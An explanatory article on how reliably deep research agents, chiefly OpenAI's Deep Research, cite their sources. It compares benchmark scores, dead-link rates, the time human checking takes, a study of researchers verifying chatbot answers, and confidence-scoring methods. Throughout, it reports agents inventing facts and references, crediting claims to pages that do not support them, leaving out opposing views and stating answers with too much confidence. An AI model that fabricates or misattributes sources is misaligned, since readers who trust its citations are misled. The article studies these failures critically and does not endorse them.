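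*CompareDR* (2026) asks its judge whether the cited page supports the claim and, separately, whether all the available evidence does. The judge can answer "partial" when a page supports only part of a claim. A page's reliability is harder to check automatically. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), the judge must search the web for independent support for a page's central claim before calling the page fabricated. Most citation scores skip this step, so an agent that accurately repeats a rumour from the page it cites gets full marks.

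### Three tests of OpenAI's agent

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 expert-written tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the citations. OpenAI's Deep Research, tested in April and May 2025, had a citation accuracy of 78%, the lowest of four research agents. Its reports contained about 41 supported citations each, which implies about 11 unsupported ones.

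On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge matched 96% of the human verdicts of "support" and 92% of those of "not support". If those rates held throughout, the true accuracy $p$ would satisfy $0.96p + 0.08(1-p) = 0.78$, which gives about 80%, so the judge's mistakes explain very little of the shortfall.

For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to several products in August 2025. OpenAI's agent, by then running on GPT-5, scored 79% on citation accuracy, the best result among the research agents. GPT-5 was also the judge, and its verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62).

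DeepTRACE also measured the share of relevant statements that none of a report's listed sources supported. For OpenAI's agent, the share was 12.5%, lower than the 21% of citations that failed, because another listed source may support a statement whose citation does not. Replacing the link fixes such a citation, but the reader has to find the right source.

More than half of the questions were on contested subjects, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. OpenAI's agent omitted opposing views in 55% of its answers to these questions.

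The third test, FINDER, comes from the phone maker OPPO. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, had experts write longer, more demanding prompts for the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 66% on these prompts.

| Citation accuracy | DeepResearch Bench | DeepTRACE | FINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
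| OpenAI | 78% | 79% | 66% |
| Google Gemini | 81% | 50% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 90% | 58% | 5% |

Perplexity's agent ranked first of these three in one test and last by far in another, so none of the tests establishes which company's citations are best. The products, the questions and some of the judges changed between tests. The results for OpenAI are more consistent, with between a fifth and a third of its agent's citations failing in 2025.

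FINDER also has a score for overall quality, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research came top with about 51 out of 100. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* presented this as a struggle to pass, but 51 is not half marks. The formula compares each report with a reference report:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{report's marks}}{\text{report's marks} + \text{reference report's marks}}$$

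A score of 50 therefore means the two reports are equally good. Gemini's agent had written the reference reports, so its score of 51 means it roughly matched its own earlier work. OpenAI's agent scored 46, which means it earned about 86% of the reference report's marks.

Fabrication was the largest category of failure that Zhang and colleagues identified, at 19%. That is a share of the failures across many agents, not of all claims. One agent stated that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, but The Decoder reported that such data is not public.

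### Links improved more than the claims they support

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether links work, using saved reports from DeepResearch Bench that included 4,121 links from OpenAI's agent. About 10% of those links were dead. Most of the dead pages had a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so they had once existed and may have been live when the agent read them. The rest, 3.5% of all the agent's links, had no archived copy and were probably invented, although the archive does not hold every page.

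Dead links were easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests each link and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two models. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits.

A working link can still lead to a weak source. Reddit accounted for 18% of GPT-5.1's citations, compared with under 1% for the other models. FutureSearch had criticised Deep Research a year earlier for using this kind of source, though some Reddit threads are useful.

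*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) scores citations separately for working links, relevance and support. The researchers ran 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a set of hard search problems that Fulford helped write. The models ran inside the researchers' own research agent, so the results do not describe OpenAI's product.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
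|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |

These models almost always linked to a real page on the right subject, but in the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, the cited page supported the sentence less often than in the versions before them. Links have clearly improved since 2025, but these results show no steady progress in support. The results predate the models available in December 2026, which may do better.

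The support scores are not comparable with the 78% from DeepResearch Bench because Onweller and colleagues marked more strictly. They counted a claim as a failure if the judge was uncertain. They also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even those the model may not have meant it to cover.

They then varied how many searches and other tool calls the agent could make. With a limit of two, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims. That share fell to 46% with a limit of ten and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which makes a model more likely to mix up its sources. The strict marking may also contribute if agents that search more write longer passages for each link.

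This could be consistent with OpenAI's finding at launch that Deep Research did better on expert tasks when it browsed more, though the two seem to conflict. An agent that reads 100 pages may be more likely to find the right answer and also to credit it to the wrong page.

### The price of checking

Suppose that a report has 60 cited claims and that the linked pages fail to support six of them. That is a better record than OpenAI's agent had in any of the three 2025 tests. A reader who checks ten claims at random has this chance of missing all six:

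$$\frac{\binom{54}{10}}{\binom{60}{10}} \approx 0.32$$

A reader who checks 10 of the report's 60 claims, at four minutes each, spends 40 minutes and still has about a one in three chance of finding no bad citations. Checking 23 takes about an hour and a half and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But finding one shows only that the report has a problem. To be sure of reaching every bad citation, the reader has to check all 60 claims, which takes four hours.

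Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on how long the research would have taken. Most of the experts in Timothy B. Lee's comparison thought that a person would need at least 10 hours to match the agent's report, so a full check would still save six hours. But the reports in DeepTRACE were much longer. OpenAI's averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or nearly 200 citations. Checking them at four minutes each would take 13 hours. Those citations pointed to only about 18 sources, so a reader who kept the pages open could work faster.

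Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* noted in May 2026 that double-checking can use up the time AI saves, and predicted that busy workers would skimp on it. Even specialists paid to evaluate reports do not normally spend four hours on one. Du and colleagues found that PhD-level evaluators took 30 to 60 minutes to review a report thoroughly, which is enough time to check 7 to 15 claims at four minutes each.

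The calculation also assumes that a reader recognises every bad claim. In *DeepFact* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists working without assistance judged claims from research reports correctly only 61% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91% over four rounds in which an AI checker could challenge a verdict by submitting evidence. The specialists had to decide whether claims were true, which is harder than comparing a claim with one page. Still, a reader with a 60% chance of recognising each unsupported claim would find only three or four of the six, even in the four-hour check.

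### How 16 researchers checked

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 researchers do this kind of checking. The team, at City St George's, University of London, recruited 11 doctoral students and five postdocs. Each spent half an hour on a task from their own work while thinking aloud, then answered questions. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot that gives much shorter answers than Deep Research.

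The researchers weighed the effort of checking against the importance of the fact. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. One noticed that the chatbot had named the wrong version of a model and ignored the error because it didn't affect the task, but then checked where a dataset came from because the task depended on it.

Prior knowledge mattered most when an answer conflicted with it. Researchers who knew a subject noticed small discrepancies and checked the source, while those new to a topic often did not check at all. Thompson had described the same problem in Deep Research.

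One successful check could also lead a user to stop checking. A postdoc who had previously seen inaccurate quotations looked up one of the chatbot's four quotations and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The postdoc accepted the quotation as correct and did not check the other three.

When the researchers did check, they usually checked outside the chatbot. They looked up titles in Google Scholar, opened the original papers and judged the authors or journals. Several asked the chatbot for better sources, but this did not always work. One asked three times and got invented references and the same two partly relevant links.

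Even with the right paper open, some researchers found nothing when they searched for the chatbot's wording, because the chatbot had paraphrased the source. One got no result for "mind perception theory" but found the passage after dropping the word "theory". Another made a mistake while checking, leaving out a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

The study suggests that a link to the exact passage, which OpenAI promised at launch, would save readers work, though it would not help those who saw no reason to click. The study does not give a success rate, and 16 people are too few to estimate one.

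### What OpenAI changed

In February 2026, OpenAI updated Deep Research and said users would have "greater control" over a report's accuracy, according to Android Central's *ChatGPT goes further with focused 'Deep Research' sources, more apps for users*. Most of the new controls affect what the agent looks for and where.

At launch, the agent asked clarifying questions and then started work. It may still ask them, but OpenAI now says they appear alongside a research plan the user can edit. Users can limit the search to chosen websites, or prioritize those sites without excluding the rest of the web. They can also watch progress, interrupt the agent to change its focus and alter its sources during the run, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

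| Change | Fault it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Misread requests, and omissions that the user can spot in the plan | Gaps that the user does not know about |
| Choice of sites | Poor source judgment | Misreporting of good sources, and omission of anything found only elsewhere |
| Interruption during the run | Research that drifts off the subject | Errors in the finished text |

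The plan is probably the most useful of these for a reader who knows the field. In Evans's example, a plan that specified "phones in use" would have shown which measure of adoption the agent would look for. Choosing sites could have kept FutureSearch's agent away from Reddit, but the user has to know which sites are good, and the agent can still misread them.

OpenAI still relies on readers to catch hallucinations and misattributions. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for research* described reports with citations as "easier to trust". Its instructions for Deep Research tell users to validate key claims and inspect citations, and OpenAI advises them to check citations again before sharing a report outside their company. Fulford took much the same position in February 2025.

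The benchmarks above cannot show whether the new controls helped, because the three tests of OpenAI's agent took place before the update, and Onweller and colleagues used a different agent. FINDER's results suggest that a more detailed plan may not make citations more accurate, since OpenAI's score was 12 points lower with the longer prompts, although the version of the agent may also have changed.

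### Agents that state their confidence

None of these controls addresses the poor calibration that OpenAI admitted at launch. One approach is to have the agent attach a confidence score to its answer. Ou, Li and colleagues at Alibaba tested this in *BrowseConf* (2025) by having two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer BrowseComp questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

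Both were badly overconfident. When they gave a confidence of 90–94%, even the better one was right only 53% of the time. But the scores still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Below 70%, almost no answers were right, while above 95% the models were right more than twice as often as overall.

Ou and colleagues used this to decide when an agent should try again. They set a threshold using a separate group of questions, and an agent that fell below it started over, up to ten attempts in all. If it never reached the threshold, it gave the answer it had been most confident in. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 34% to 52%, averaging fewer than four attempts per question. Running the model ten times on every question and taking the most common answer reached 48%.

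The models were instructed to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find one, so they could express doubt only through the confidence score. Deep Research similarly tended to avoid choosing "unknown" in OpenAI's own tests, so a score might reveal uncertainty that its reports do not show.

BrowseComp answers are short, and each needs only one score. A long report would need a score for every claim, which is harder, and Ou and colleagues did not test it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was working on ways for its models to indicate certainty and was experimenting with "confessions", separate notes that disclose when a model made something up or was unsure.

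Even imperfect scores could make checking much more efficient. Suppose the agent marked 15 of the 60 claims in the earlier example as doubtful, including five of the six unsupported ones. A reader could check those 15 in an hour and find five unsupported claims, compared with one or two if the 15 were chosen at random.
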